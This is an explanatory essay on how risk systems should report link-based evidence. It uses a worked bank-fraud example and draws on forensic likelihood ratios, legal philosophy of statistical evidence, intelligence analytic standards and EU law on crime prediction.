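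Outsiders can't easily check how well the review works. DHS updated its list of AI systems in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had lowered some risk ratings, in one case without explanation and after erasing details of the safeguards. ICE moved a number-plate analysis tool back to a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". The department did raise the rating of one airport screening tool. An agency could test whether review catches errors by inserting some leads it knows are wrong and counting how many the officers reject.

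### How a probability becomes a yes

An officer either stops a car or doesn't, so a probability has to become a decision. Many systems do this with a threshold. If a bank flags every customer with at least a 2% probability of fraud, a customer at 2.9% and one at 47% get the same flag, and an analyst who sees only the flag can't tell which customer has the higher probability.

A threshold can also turn a small error into a wrong decision. If the bank uses its overall figure of 2.9% for everyone with a link, it will flag all of them. But the correct figure for those outside the district with more fraud is about 1%, which is below the bank's threshold, so it would wrongly flag about 2,050 customers.

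Caveats are easily lost when people pass on a result. A bank's system might display "2.9% probability of fraud, based on one unverified payment". The analyst, who has only a short box to fill in, writes "linked to known fraudster". A colleague then summarises the case for another bank as "suspected fraud associate". Nobody has lied, but the second bank cannot recover the 2.9% or learn that the evidence was a single payment.

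The result may then return as apparently new evidence. Suppose the second bank puts the customer on a shared warning list, and the first bank's system gives an entry on that list a likelihood ratio of 10. The estimated probability of fraud rises from 2.9% to 23%, although both banks are relying on the same payment. To prevent this, the entry would have to show where the suspicion came from.

A warning label may not help if people ignore it. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he hadn't committed. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that a face recognition search had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his driving licence photo. The document with the match carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

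The police looked for more evidence, but what they found wasn't independent. They showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had not seen the theft, only the same video, and she picked out Williams. The software had chosen his photograph because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the two was likely to see the resemblance too. Her choice added much less evidence than an eyewitness's would have.

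### When watching people creates more links

A flag can change the records that the system later uses. If the bank looks more closely at flagged customers, it will discover more of their contacts, and some of those will be known fraudsters. Suppose the bank finds a second link to a known fraudster for 30% of the 300 fraudsters with one link (90 people) and 10% of the 9,990 honest customers with one link (999 people).

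The second link has a likelihood ratio of 3 for these customers, so their probability of fraud is 8.3%. But a system that treats every link as independent evidence with a ratio of 30 would display 47%. The 999 honest customers would look far more suspicious, though they had done nothing new. Customers whom the bank never flagged might have just as many such contacts, but nobody would have checked.

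In 2013, Chicago's police listed 426 people whom a model rated as most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model used arrest records, including whether someone had been arrested alongside a person who later became a homicide victim. The police intended the list partly to protect people by warning them and offering help.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the research organisation RAND evaluated the list in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who weren't, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers may have used the list to find leads in shooting cases. The police replied that RAND had tested an early version of the model, which they had since improved. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

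The extra arrests make the arrest records harder to interpret, though they don't prove that the police arrested the wrong people. If being on the list raised someone's chance of arrest, a model trained on later arrests would seem accurate partly because officers had acted on its predictions. Each new arrest could also link the person to anyone arrested at the same time, making those people look riskier too.

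## Which number to report, and what no number shows

A system that finds a customer's link to a known fraudster could report either the strength of the evidence (a likelihood ratio of 30) or the probability of fraud (2.9%). Forensic scientists face the same choice when they report to a court. Many think an expert should give only the likelihood ratio, because the probability also depends on a prior, and whoever decides the case should set the prior.

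Paternity tests show what can go wrong otherwise. *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments* (Thompson, Vuille and colleagues, 2013) explains that analysts in civil cases often assume the accused man has a 50% probability of being the father before they consider the DNA evidence. They then report a DNA result with a likelihood ratio of 1 million as a 99.9999% probability of paternity. They make the same assumption for every man, even one who was infertile and in space when the child was conceived. American criminal courts have generally not allowed such figures, because assuming a 50% probability of guilt conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

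An expert could instead work out a realistic prior from the other evidence. But experts have no special skill in judging alibis, and they may know things that the rules of evidence keep from the jury. The jury could also count testimony twice, if an expert has already raised the prior because of a witness the jury hears.

Experts who identify the dead do use priors. Budowle, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications*, wanted guidelines for computing them objectively. Biedermann, Taroni and Margot (2012), in *Reply to Budowle, Ge, Chakraborty and Gill-King*, answered that a prior expresses personal belief and should not be computed. In practice, a prior can involve both calculation and judgement. *Molecular Identification of the Italian Soldiers Found in the Second World War* (2025) based its prior on the 27 victims in a mass grave and required a probability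 of 99.9% for an identification. If a family's missing soldier was equally likely to be any of the 27, the prior odds were 1 to 26, and an identification needed a likelihood ratio of about 26,000. Anyone can check the number of bodies, but deciding that the soldier was in that grave takes judgement.

### Whether the likelihood ratio is any more objective

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that the likelihood ratio is also one person's judgement. Under Bayes' theorem, a juror multiplies her own prior odds by her own likelihood ratio. The theorem doesn't require her to use the expert's, which may rest on assumptions she would reject.

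One such assumption is how probable each innocent explanation is. A likelihood ratio averages over all the ways in which someone could be guilty and all the ways in which they could be innocent, so it contains priors of its own. The bank's figure of 30, for example, averages over customers inside and outside the district with more fraud:

(0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 4%) / (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.226%) = 30

Half of the fraudsters live in the district, but only a tenth of the honest customers do. Now suppose the customer uses a branch that draws half of its customers from the district. About 90% of that branch's fraudsters would live there, and the calculation becomes

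(0.9 × 56% + 0.1 × 4%) / (0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 0.226%) = 12

Nobody has changed the records or made a mistake. The two ratios differ because they compare the customer with different people.

The choice of statistical model also affects the number. Lund and Iyer took a textbook example in which police compare glass from a broken window with fragments found on a suspect. To judge how unusual the resemblance is, an expert estimates how much glass varies from window to window, using measurements of 2,269 samples. Three ways of smoothing the same measurements gave likelihood ratios of 196, 184 and 72.

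Another of their examples used simulated fingerprints and a program that scores how similar two prints are. In 100,000 comparisons between different fingers, the highest score was 36. For a score of 37, the data could set a minimum for the likelihood ratio but no maximum, so any single figure would have come largely from the expert's model.

Lund and Iyer propose that experts show how much the ratio depends on such choices:

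1. Choose a test that any reasonable model must pass, such as fitting the reference data closely enough.
2. Calculate the ratio with a wide variety of models that pass, and report the lowest and highest results.
3. Add further assumptions and report how much each one narrows the range.

They call the set of assumptions a lattice and the ranges an uncertainty pyramid. A small version for the bank could vary the share of customers without a tie to a known fraudster whose records wrongly show one:

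| Assumed share with a false link | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5% | 30 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% to 2% | 12 to 49 | 1.2% to 4.7% |
| 0.1% to 5%, to allow for common names | 6 to 49 | 0.6% to 4.7% |

The customer is very probably honest in every row, so an analyst deciding whether to freeze the account can largely ignore the range. But if the bank investigates everyone above 2%, the choice of assumption could decide whether it investigates this customer. Lund and Iyer don't say how narrow a range has to be. They expect experts to mostly agree about good DNA samples from one or a few people.

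Some Bayesians reply that a range for a likelihood ratio makes no sense, because the ratio already takes the expert's uncertainty into account. That is reasonable if the analyst has to decide immediately. But the range is useful to an analyst who can check the record first, because a wide range shows that checking could change the answer a lot.

### The argument from irrelevant evidence

*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2018), a response to a paper with the same main title, defends the likelihood ratio as the only logical measure of the value of evidence. Its argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good and doesn't rely on decision theory.

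Suppose the value of the evidence depends only on *x*, its probability if the claim is true, and *y*, its probability if the claim is false. If we add to the evidence that a fair coin landed heads, both probabilities halve, but the value can't change because the coin is irrelevant to the claim. The same is true of any irrelevant event, whatever its probability, so the value must stay the same whenever *x* and *y* shrink in proportion. It must therefore be the ratio *x*/*y* or something calculated from it.

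For the bank's link, *x* is 30% and *y* is 1%. With the coin, they become 15% and 0.5%. The ratio is still 30, but the difference falls from 29 percentage points to 14.5, so the difference can't be a good measure of strength.

This is a good argument against other measures, but it doesn't answer Lund and Iyer's main objection. Two experts can agree that the value of the glass evidence is *x*/*y* and still get 196 and 72, because they disagree about *y*. Aitken and colleagues show which quantity an expert should estimate, but the expert still has to say how uncertain the estimate is.

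### The presumption of innocence

Some critics want likelihood ratios kept out of criminal trials. They argue that a juror needs a prior probability of guilt to use one. If the prior is zero, as the presumption of innocence seems to require, no evidence can raise it, since any number multiplied by zero is zero. If it is above zero, the juror has presumed some guilt before hearing the evidence.

Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial* (2025), replies that the presumption of innocence is a rule about how the state must treat people until it has proved its case, not a factual claim that the defendant didn't do it. If it were a factual claim, no court could justify holding a trial. A juror can respect the presumption by assuming at the start that the defendant is no more likely to be guilty than anyone else who could have committed the crime. In a city of a million people, that is a prior of one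 in a million, and even DNA evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 million would raise it only to about 50%.

This answers the problem of the zero, but Sallavaci isn't consistent about what should replace it. Sallavaci also says that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start of a trial, which is the 50% prior that Thompson and colleagues criticise in paternity cases. A prior of one in a million is much easier to reconcile with presuming someone innocent. Using the bank's base rate of 0.1% similarly means treating the customer like any other until there is evidence about him.

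Sallavaci also argues that an expert's ratio usually addresses a narrower question than guilt. Forensic scientists separate the questions of whose DNA it is, whether it came from blood, what someone did to leave it there, and whether that was a crime. A very large ratio for whose DNA it is may be only weak evidence of guilt if the defendant could have touched the object innocently.

### Searching a population without a suspect

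The case for leaving the prior to the decision maker depends on that person knowing something the expert doesn't. Jurors do, because they have heard the alibi and the witnesses. But an analyst who opens an alert about a customer nobody suspected has only the alert, while the bank's system has the fraud rate. If the system reports only the ratio of 30, the analyst has to guess the fraud rate and may well mistake the ratio for the odds of fraud.

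*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (2024) gives an example from ballistics. If the police found a gun by searching a list of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to be the right one, even a likelihood ratio of 10,000 puts the odds that it fired the shot at only about 1 to 10.

A search can supply its own prior. Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni (2012), in *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings*, imagine a crime on an island of *N* people, any of whom is equally likely to have left a bloodstain. A suspect's DNA matches, and a share γ of people would match by chance. The probability that the suspect left the stain is

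1 / (1 + γ(*N* − 1))

If γ is 1% and the island has 1,001 people, this probability is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a database search has also ruled out 500 of the other islanders, it rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%. The second calculation doesn't apply to the bank, which has 1,000 fraudsters to find instead of one culprit, so clearing one linked customer barely raises the probability that another is a fraudster.

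Thompson and colleagues accept that an expert who makes the final decision must use a prior, as when a coroner has full responsibility for deciding how someone died. They add that the danger of double counting returns if the coroner later testifies at a criminal trial. A bank that lets its system freeze accounts automatically is in a similar position to the coroner, since nobody later in the process can supply a prior. Double counting could also occur if the bank passes its probability to another bank that has some of the same evidence.

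So for a search, the system should report the probability, the base rate behind it, and the likelihood ratio. An analyst who knows more about the customer can then replace the base rate with a better prior. An analyst who sees only "2.9%" and a note about the link might multiply the odds by 30 again and get 47%.

### When a high probability comes only from statistics

Few people would want the bank to treat a customer as a fraudster on a 2.9% probability. But several links together can produce a much higher one. Suppose links to three particular fraudsters are independent and each has a ratio of 30. About 27 of the bank's 1,000 fraudsters would have all three links, and so would about one of its 999,000 honest customers. A customer with all three is therefore 96% likely to be a fraudster. Can the bank conclude that a particular one of these 28 people is a fraudster?

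Philosophers have mostly discussed this question through court cases. Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* begins with a bus that forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car in 1941. Nobody got a good look at the bus, but only one company ran a line on that street, so the bus probably belonged to that company. Civil courts are supposed to find for whichever side is more likely to be right. The court still ruled against the driver, and the appeal judge said it wasn't enough that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her.

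*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of the problem. In one, the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area. In the other, a witness says the bus was blue, and such witnesses are right 70% of the time. Courts will normally accept the testimony but not the market share as evidence, although the risk of error is the same. In a similar example, 1,000 people attend an event but only ten bought tickets. Each person is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, but it seems wrong to convict any one of them on that basis.

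Courts aren't entirely consistent about this. In 1980, a Michigan court held the rental firm Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith doubts that this evidence was purely statistical, since the truck carried the firm's name.

#### A causal connection

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that a court needs evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the witness is right, a blue bus going past caused her to say the bus was blue, but the company's market share had no such connection to the accident. At the bank, a payment has a causal connection to the fraud if it was the customer's cut of the stolen money, while an address he shares with a fraudster usually has none.

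But witnesses can be wrong. If the witness lied and the bus was red, no blue bus caused her testimony, yet a court with no reason to doubt her would still have been right to rely on it. Whether the testimony meets Thomson's condition therefore depends on facts the court may not know.

#### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues think the important difference is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. In their lottery example, if your ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, you don't know that it has lost, because you would believe the same thing if it had won. If the ticket instead had, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance, but the winning numbers in the newspaper aren't yours, you do know that you lost. The chance that you won is still one in a million, allowing for a misprint, but the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers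 if you had won.

If the bus had been red, the witness probably wouldn't have said "blue", but the company would have had the same market share. John would have been in the same crowd even if he had bought a ticket.

The bank needs to know whether the record would exist if this customer were honest. Only 1% of honest customers have a link, but that figure describes honest customers in general, so it doesn't settle the question for him. If the record shows that he lives with his brother, a known fraudster, it would exist whether or not he had committed fraud himself. But a record of his brother sending him a tenth of the proceeds after every theft probably wouldn't exist if he were honest.

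Smith objects that a court can't check whether its evidence is sensitive without first deciding who is guilty. In his example, 100 people, including Joe, carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. If Joe is an opportunistic thief, he would have left empty-handed had he not stolen a television, so the evidence against him is sensitive. If he is the one who paid, it isn't. The court has the same evidence in both cases, and it shouldn't convict him in either. The bank has a similar problem with a payment of unknown purpose, which might be stolen money or payment for a bicycle.

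#### Normic support

Smith proposes that evidence must give a claim normic support, meaning that if the evidence were true but the claim false, the situation would need more explanation than if both were true. If the witness said "blue" and the bus was red, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo. But if Joe turns out to have paid, nothing special needs explaining, because somebody must have paid.

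On this account, the bank can't conclude from three shared addresses that a customer is a fraudster. One of the 28 people with three links is honest, and it could just as well be him. A message in which he agrees to pass on stolen money is different because, if he is honest, there must be an explanation for it, perhaps that someone else was using his phone.

However, relying on normic support can lead to more mistakes. Smith accepts that a verdict based on a witness may be more likely to be wrong than one based on a statistic, but would still allow only the verdict based on the witness. Enoch and colleagues also find it unclear what makes a situation "call for explanation". For example, a customer's three links to fraudsters might seem to need explaining even if the customer is honest, though being the fraudsters' landlord would explain them.

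#### Belief and credence

Lara Buchak (2014), in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, distinguishes believing something from having a high degree of confidence, or credence, in it. In her example, someone steals your phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were. If all you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, you should be about 91% confident that it was Jake. But you shouldn't believe that he did it, and you shouldn't blame him, because blame requires belief. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, lists both belief and knowledge among the reasons unrelated to accuracy for rejecting statistical evidence.

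An analyst at the bank could be 96% confident that a customer with three links is a fraudster, and could honestly write "96%", but shouldn't write "is a fraudster". This distinction between confidence and belief is useful for wording a report, but it is incomplete as an explanation, because Buchak still needs a reason why a 91% statistic can't justify a belief when a less reliable witness can. The bank also may not need a belief in order to act. You can sensibly avoid a deli with a poor hygiene record without believing that today's sandwich is bad, and a bank might delay a payment for the same sort of reason.

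#### Only the numbers matter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes these cases as a key challenge to the view that courts should reason with probabilities. A committed probabilist can reply that our intuitions are wrong, and that if 96% is enough from a witness, it is also enough from three links. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* answers the common complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary by pointing out that "reasonable doubt" also needs a cutoff.

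Enoch and colleagues partly support the probabilist. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, and conclude that courts shouldn't value knowledge above accuracy.

They still distrust statistical evidence, because of its effect on incentives. If a court would convict John just for being in the stadium, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. If the bank closed the account of everyone with three links, a customer whose relatives were fraudsters would lose his account however honest he was. This is the best objection to the probabilist, because it doesn't depend on a theory of knowledge. It is weaker against investigations than against punishments, since an honest customer under investigation can still be cleared.

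### Conduct and company

A probability doesn't show whether the evidence behind it concerns what a person did or only whom they know. Take two customers who are each 96% likely to be fraudsters. One has three links to known fraudsters. The other's phone was used to log in to a victim's account minutes before money disappeared from it. If the analyst asks about the login, the second customer may be able to show that someone had stolen his phone. The first customer can only confirm that he knows the people he is linked to.

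A report should therefore state separately whether the evidence is about the customer's own conduct or only about the people he is connected to. Some records are hard to classify. A payment to a fraudster is something the customer did, but it is suspicious only because of who received it. In that case the report could say that he made one payment to a known fraudster and that the bank doesn't know what it was for.

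Evidence about a person's conduct isn't always stronger than evidence about their connections. Logging in at three in the morning is conduct, but its likelihood ratio might be only 2, compared with 30 for the link. A system also shouldn't lower the probability just because the evidence is only about connections. If 27 of the 28 customers with three links are fraudsters, the calibrated probability of fraud for such a customer is 96%.

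## What a truthful report contains

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A bank could truthfully describe the linked customer, who has a 2.9% chance of being a fraudster, in any of these ways:

| Statement | What makes it true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Linked to a known fraudster" | The bank has a record of a payment between them | 9,990 honest customers have a link too |
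| "29 times the average risk" | 2.9% is 29 times 0.1% | The average risk is only 0.1% |
| "97% match" | A model trained on equal numbers of fraudsters and others gives the customer a score of 0.97 | Only 1 customer in 1,000 is a fraudster |
| "97% likely to be honest" | 97.1% of customers with a link are honest | The average customer is 99.9% likely to be honest |

The first three statements would make most analysts too suspicious, while the last might persuade them to close a case that deserves a quick look. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression, and classes it as a form of deception. A developer who chose "97% match" to make the software look impressive would be paltering. Carelessness wouldn't count as paltering, but it would leave the analyst just as wrong. So developers need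 to check what readers believe after reading a report, as well as whether each sentence is true.

### Ten items and the mistakes they prevent

1. The exact claim. "Is a fraudster", "knows a fraudster" and "will commit fraud next year" have different probabilities. If the report names the claim, an analyst is less likely to take strong evidence that two people know each other for strong evidence of fraud.
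2. What the bank observed, separately from what it inferred. The bank observed one payment on a certain date. "Associate" is an inference, and an analyst who sees only that word doesn't know what to check. This item should also make clear whether the evidence concerns the customer's own conduct or only the people the customer is connected to.
3. The reliability of the record. The bank's records wrongly show a link for only 0.5% of customers who have no tie to a known fraudster, which sounds excellent. But real ties are so rare that these errors account for about 48% of all recorded links. The analyst needs the 48%, because that is the chance that this particular link is false.
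4. The reference class and its base rate. Here they are all the bank's customers and 1 in 1,000. Without them, an analyst has to guess how common fraud is, and may start from even odds.
5. The likelihood ratio, with a range. The ratio is 30, or anywhere from 12 to 49 if the rate of false links could be between 0.1% and 2%. An analyst needs it to combine the link with other evidence. A number is also safer than the word "weak", since readers sometimes take weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.
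6. Innocent explanations. The payment might have been for a bicycle or a share of the rent. An analyst who can't think of an innocent explanation may assume there isn't one. But the analyst shouldn't lower the probability again because of these explanations, since the 1% of honest customers who have a link already includes people who bought bicycles.
7. Whether several links are really one piece of evidence. For links to two brothers who share a house, the report should give the joint ratio of 45. If it gives two separate ratios of 30, somebody will multiply them and get 900.
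8. The resulting probability, as a count of people. "29 of every 1,000 customers with this link are fraudsters" is hard to confuse with the likelihood ratio, which analysts might otherwise read as odds of 30 to 1 in favour of guilt.
9. How well the bank has tested the estimate. Suppose it investigated 500 linked customers chosen at random and found 14 fraudsters. That fits an estimate of 2.9%, but with so few fraudsters, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.7% to 4.6%. The report should give the date of the test as well.
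10. What would raise or lower the estimate. If the analyst confirms that the customer really has a tie to the fraudster, the ratio rises to 59 and the probability to 59/(59 + 999), or 5.6%. If the link turns out to be false, the probability falls to 0.07%, slightly below average. An analyst who knows this can see that checking the link is worthwhile, and that even a real tie would leave the customer very probably honest.

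The date of a test matters because the test can become outdated. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. Researchers had published a validation study of OxRec in the Netherlands, but an investigation found that the tool relied on outdated data and had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it.

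### The report for the linked customer

Using these items, the bank's report could read as follows:

> This customer is probably not a fraudster. About 29 of every 1,000 customers with a link like this one are fraudsters (plausible range 12 to 47), compared with 1 in 1,000 of all customers. The bank's only evidence against the customer is one payment to a known fraudster's account on 3 March, and the payment's purpose is unknown. Such links are 30 times as common among fraudsters (30%) as among other customers (1%), with a plausible range of 12 to 49 times. About half of them reflect no real relationship, and this payment could have been for a purchase or a shared bill. In 2026 the bank investigated 500 randomly chosen customers with such links and found 14 fraudsters. The next step is to find out what the payment was for. A real relationship would raise the estimate to 56 in 1,000, and a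 mistaken link would lower it below 1 in 1,000.

A screen with room for only one line could show this instead:

> About 29 in 1,000 customers with this link are fraudsters (all customers: 1 in 1,000). Basis: one unchecked payment.

The short version leaves out the likelihood ratio and both ranges. An analyst who reads only this version will still know roughly the right probability and how little evidence there is. The bank shouldn't put a red "high risk" label beside the short version, because many analysts would read the label and skip the sentence.

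### American intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have had written rules for expressing uncertainty since 2007. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, after the 9/11 attacks and a mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons that gave levels of confidence without explaining them. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved another revision in June 2023.

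The directive, as amended in 2022, separates likelihood (how probable an event is) from confidence (how good the basis for the judgement is). An analyst who states a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have high confidence that fraud is very unlikely" would break this rule, and a hurried reader might remember only "fraud" and "high confidence".

The linked customer's likelihood of fraud is 2.9%. The bank might be only moderately confident in that figure, because it isn't sure how many of its links are false. Even if it removed that doubt, the bank could still find that the customer was very probably honest.

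Many of the ten items are also in the directive, which requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. Analysts must also put the main message first, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change their conclusion.

But the directive doesn't require a base rate or a likelihood ratio. Its scale of probability words is also too coarse for rare events, because the lowest term starts at 1%, above the average customer's 0.1%. The directive doesn't apply to purely law enforcement information.

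### Police grading of intelligence

British police grade each piece of intelligence with a system called 3×5×2, which the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* explains. An officer grades the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. A letter then shows how the source knows the information:

- A: the source knows it directly, for example from seeing it happen.
- B: the source knows it indirectly, but separate intelligence corroborates it.
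- C: the source heard it from someone else.
- D: there is no way to assess it.
- E: the officer suspects that it is false.

The last part is a code for whether other organisations may receive the information freely or only under conditions.

Grade B requires independent corroboration, which can't come from the same original source. This would help prevent a report from being used to corroborate itself, a problem that banks also face. Under this rule, a bank couldn't corroborate its suspicion with an entry on another bank's warning list if that entry came from the first bank's own report.

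The grades apply to the information, not to conclusions drawn from it. The bank's payment system is a reliable source and recorded the payment directly, so "the customer paid a known fraudster" would probably get the top grade, 1A. The probability that the customer is a fraudster is 2.9%, and the scheme has nowhere to record that. If someone copied "1A" next to the word "fraud", the grade would make a weak inference look solid.

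Readers also don't see why a source received a poor grade. Officers record their reasons in a risk assessment that stays inside the intelligence unit, because the details could identify an informant. A bank reporting on its own database has no informant to protect, so it can explain why a link may be false.

### Article 7 of the Law Enforcement Directive

The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), sets data protection rules for police forces, prosecutors and other bodies with public powers to deal with crime. Article 7 requires EU countries to ensure that these authorities distinguish, as far as possible, personal data based on facts from personal data based on personal assessments. When an authority passes data on, it must include, as far as possible, the information the recipient needs to judge whether the data are accurate, complete, reliable and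 up to date. If the data turn out to be wrong, the authority must tell the recipient without delay.

Article 6 requires authorities to distinguish, where possible, between people they have serious grounds to suspect and people who are merely contacts or associates of suspects. A database that put both groups under "persons of interest" would blur this distinction.

*The Law Enforcement Directive*, a paper on conceptual problems in the law, lists the sometimes unclear line between fact and assessment as one of three sources of ambiguity. For example, it is a fact that fraud software gave a customer a score of 0.97, but the score is an assessment of the customer, and it isn't obviously a "personal" one if no person made it. It would be safest to label the score as an assessment and the payment as a fact.

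An ordinary bank doesn't have to follow Article 7, but it would do well to copy the article's duty to send corrections. It would need to keep a list of everyone who had received the report. Without one, it might discover that the payment was for a bicycle but not know whom to tell, and a second bank could go on treating the customer as a suspect.

The three standards overlap with the ten items to different degrees:

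| What the standard requires | Directive 203 | Police grading | Article 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating observation from inference | Yes | Partly, through grades A to C | As far as possible |
| Reliability of the record | Yes | Yes | As far as possible |
| Independent corroboration | Not explicitly | For grade B | No |
| Other explanations | Yes | No | No |
| Probability of the claim | In seven ranges | No | No |
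| Base rate and likelihood ratio | No | No | No |
| What would change the estimate | Where appropriate | No | No |

A bank could follow all three and still leave an analyst unable to work out the 2.9%.

### The EU ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

Some uses of AI are illegal no matter how good the report is. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Union's *Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

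The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a police tool that rates children as more likely to offend because a sibling or friend has a high rating. The police then monitor those children. The Commission thinks the Act's ban is likely to cover this. The Commission would allow a forecast of crime in an area, but says the ban in principle covers a tool that counts living in a high-crime area against someone.

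The ban depends on the kind of evidence, not its strength. Three independent links to fraudsters could make someone 96% likely to be a fraudster, but a police force that predicted crime from those links alone might still break the law. A payment is harder to classify. It is a verifiable fact linked to a crime if it was the person's share of stolen money, but not if it was for a bicycle. Police who don't know what the payment was for can't be sure that the exception applies.

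The ban probably does not cover the hypothetical bank when it looks for fraud to protect its own business. The ban may apply if a law requires the bank to assess customers' risk of money laundering. Even then, the Commission considers the practice legal if the bank uses only the objective, verifiable data specified in that law and a person checks the predictions.

The Commission said its guidelines are not binding when it released them in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the ban is narrow. It doesn't cover predictions about companies or administrative offences, and the Act exempts systems used only for national security.

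The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording on crime prediction unchanged. It added bans to Article 5 on AI-generated child abuse material and on intimate images made without consent, which took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

A police tool that is exempt from the ban because it supports a human assessment counts as high-risk. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits and interpret its output correctly, which would be difficult if the output were only "97% match". But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Data protection and criminal procedure law apply in the meantime.

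### When to report nothing

Sometimes a system shouldn't report a link at all. Suppose a police force's only evidence is one link, and the law doesn't allow police to act on a link alone. A report naming the person would have no proper use, but it could still damage the person's reputation or attract more surveillance. Under a similar principle in Directive 203, analysts should include personal information only as it relates to a specific analytic purpose.

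A bank, by contrast, can lawfully review its own customer's account. Whether it should do so depends partly on the costs. If a review costs $20 and catching a fraudster saves $1,000, a review is worthwhile when

probability of fraud × $1,000 > $20

or when the probability is above 2%. Freezing an account has a much higher threshold because it harms honest customers. If wrongly freezing an account does $500 of harm and rightly freezing one saves $1,000, the probability has to be above one third. At 2.9%, the linked customer's account is worth a review but nowhere near a freeze.

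This calculation sets a minimum, since the law may forbid a step that would save the bank money, and honest customers may reasonably object to being reviewed repeatedly because of who they know.

### When to leave out the probability

A system should also not give a probability when it has no good basis for one. For example, it may be unable to tell which of two people with the same name made the payment. The bank may never have measured how many honest customers have this type of link. Or nobody may have tested the estimate on a group the customer belongs to.

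In these cases, the system can still report what it observed, followed by "no estimate" and the reason. A language model working only from a customer's file will often have no basis for an estimate. If an analyst asks for a percentage anyway, the model can produce one, but it would be a guess that the analyst could mistake for a measurement.

"No estimate" has to look different from a low estimate. An analyst could take an empty box to mean that the system had cleared the customer. Blanks can also reveal what a system is withholding. Suppose the screen shows "no concerns" for customers without links and nothing for customers whose links are too weak to report. Analysts will soon learn that a blank means weak links. The screen could truthfully show "Estimated fraud risk below 2%" for both groups, which would treat them alike.

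### Withholding evidence can mislead too

The main objection to leaving out weak evidence is that it adds up. Suppose there are five independent pieces of evidence against a customer, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. Together they multiply the odds of fraud by 5⁵, or 3,125, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 76%. A system that withheld every item with a ratio below 10 would report nothing, and the analyst would think the customer was average.

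Withholding weak evidence can also hurt innocent customers. If a system reports a link but leaves out weak evidence in the customer's favour, such as a long history of ordinary payments, the customer will look guiltier than the bank's data justify.

Directive 203 also says that analysts should present every judgement that would be useful to the reader, and shouldn't avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong. This is a good rule, but it doesn't mean that a system has to report every item separately. The system can calculate a probability from all the evidence, for and against, and then use it to decide whether to send a report. It would send one about the customer with five weak items, but might not about the customer with a single weak link.

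The bank could keep the unreported link on file, with its likelihood ratio, in case an analyst later opened the case for another reason. British police have a similar option in handling condition A1, which lets the recipient combine a piece of intelligence with other intelligence but not act on it directly. The bank shouldn't keep stored links forever. The Law Enforcement Directive requires time limits for erasing personal data or for reviewing whether an authority still needs it, and a bank would do well to set similar limits.

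### Long caveats

Another objection is that nobody will read the full report. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, most readers who had a link to a table of meanings never opened it, and the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams despite a printed warning. If the bank sent the full report for all 10,290 linked customers, its analysts would have about 1.5 million words to read.

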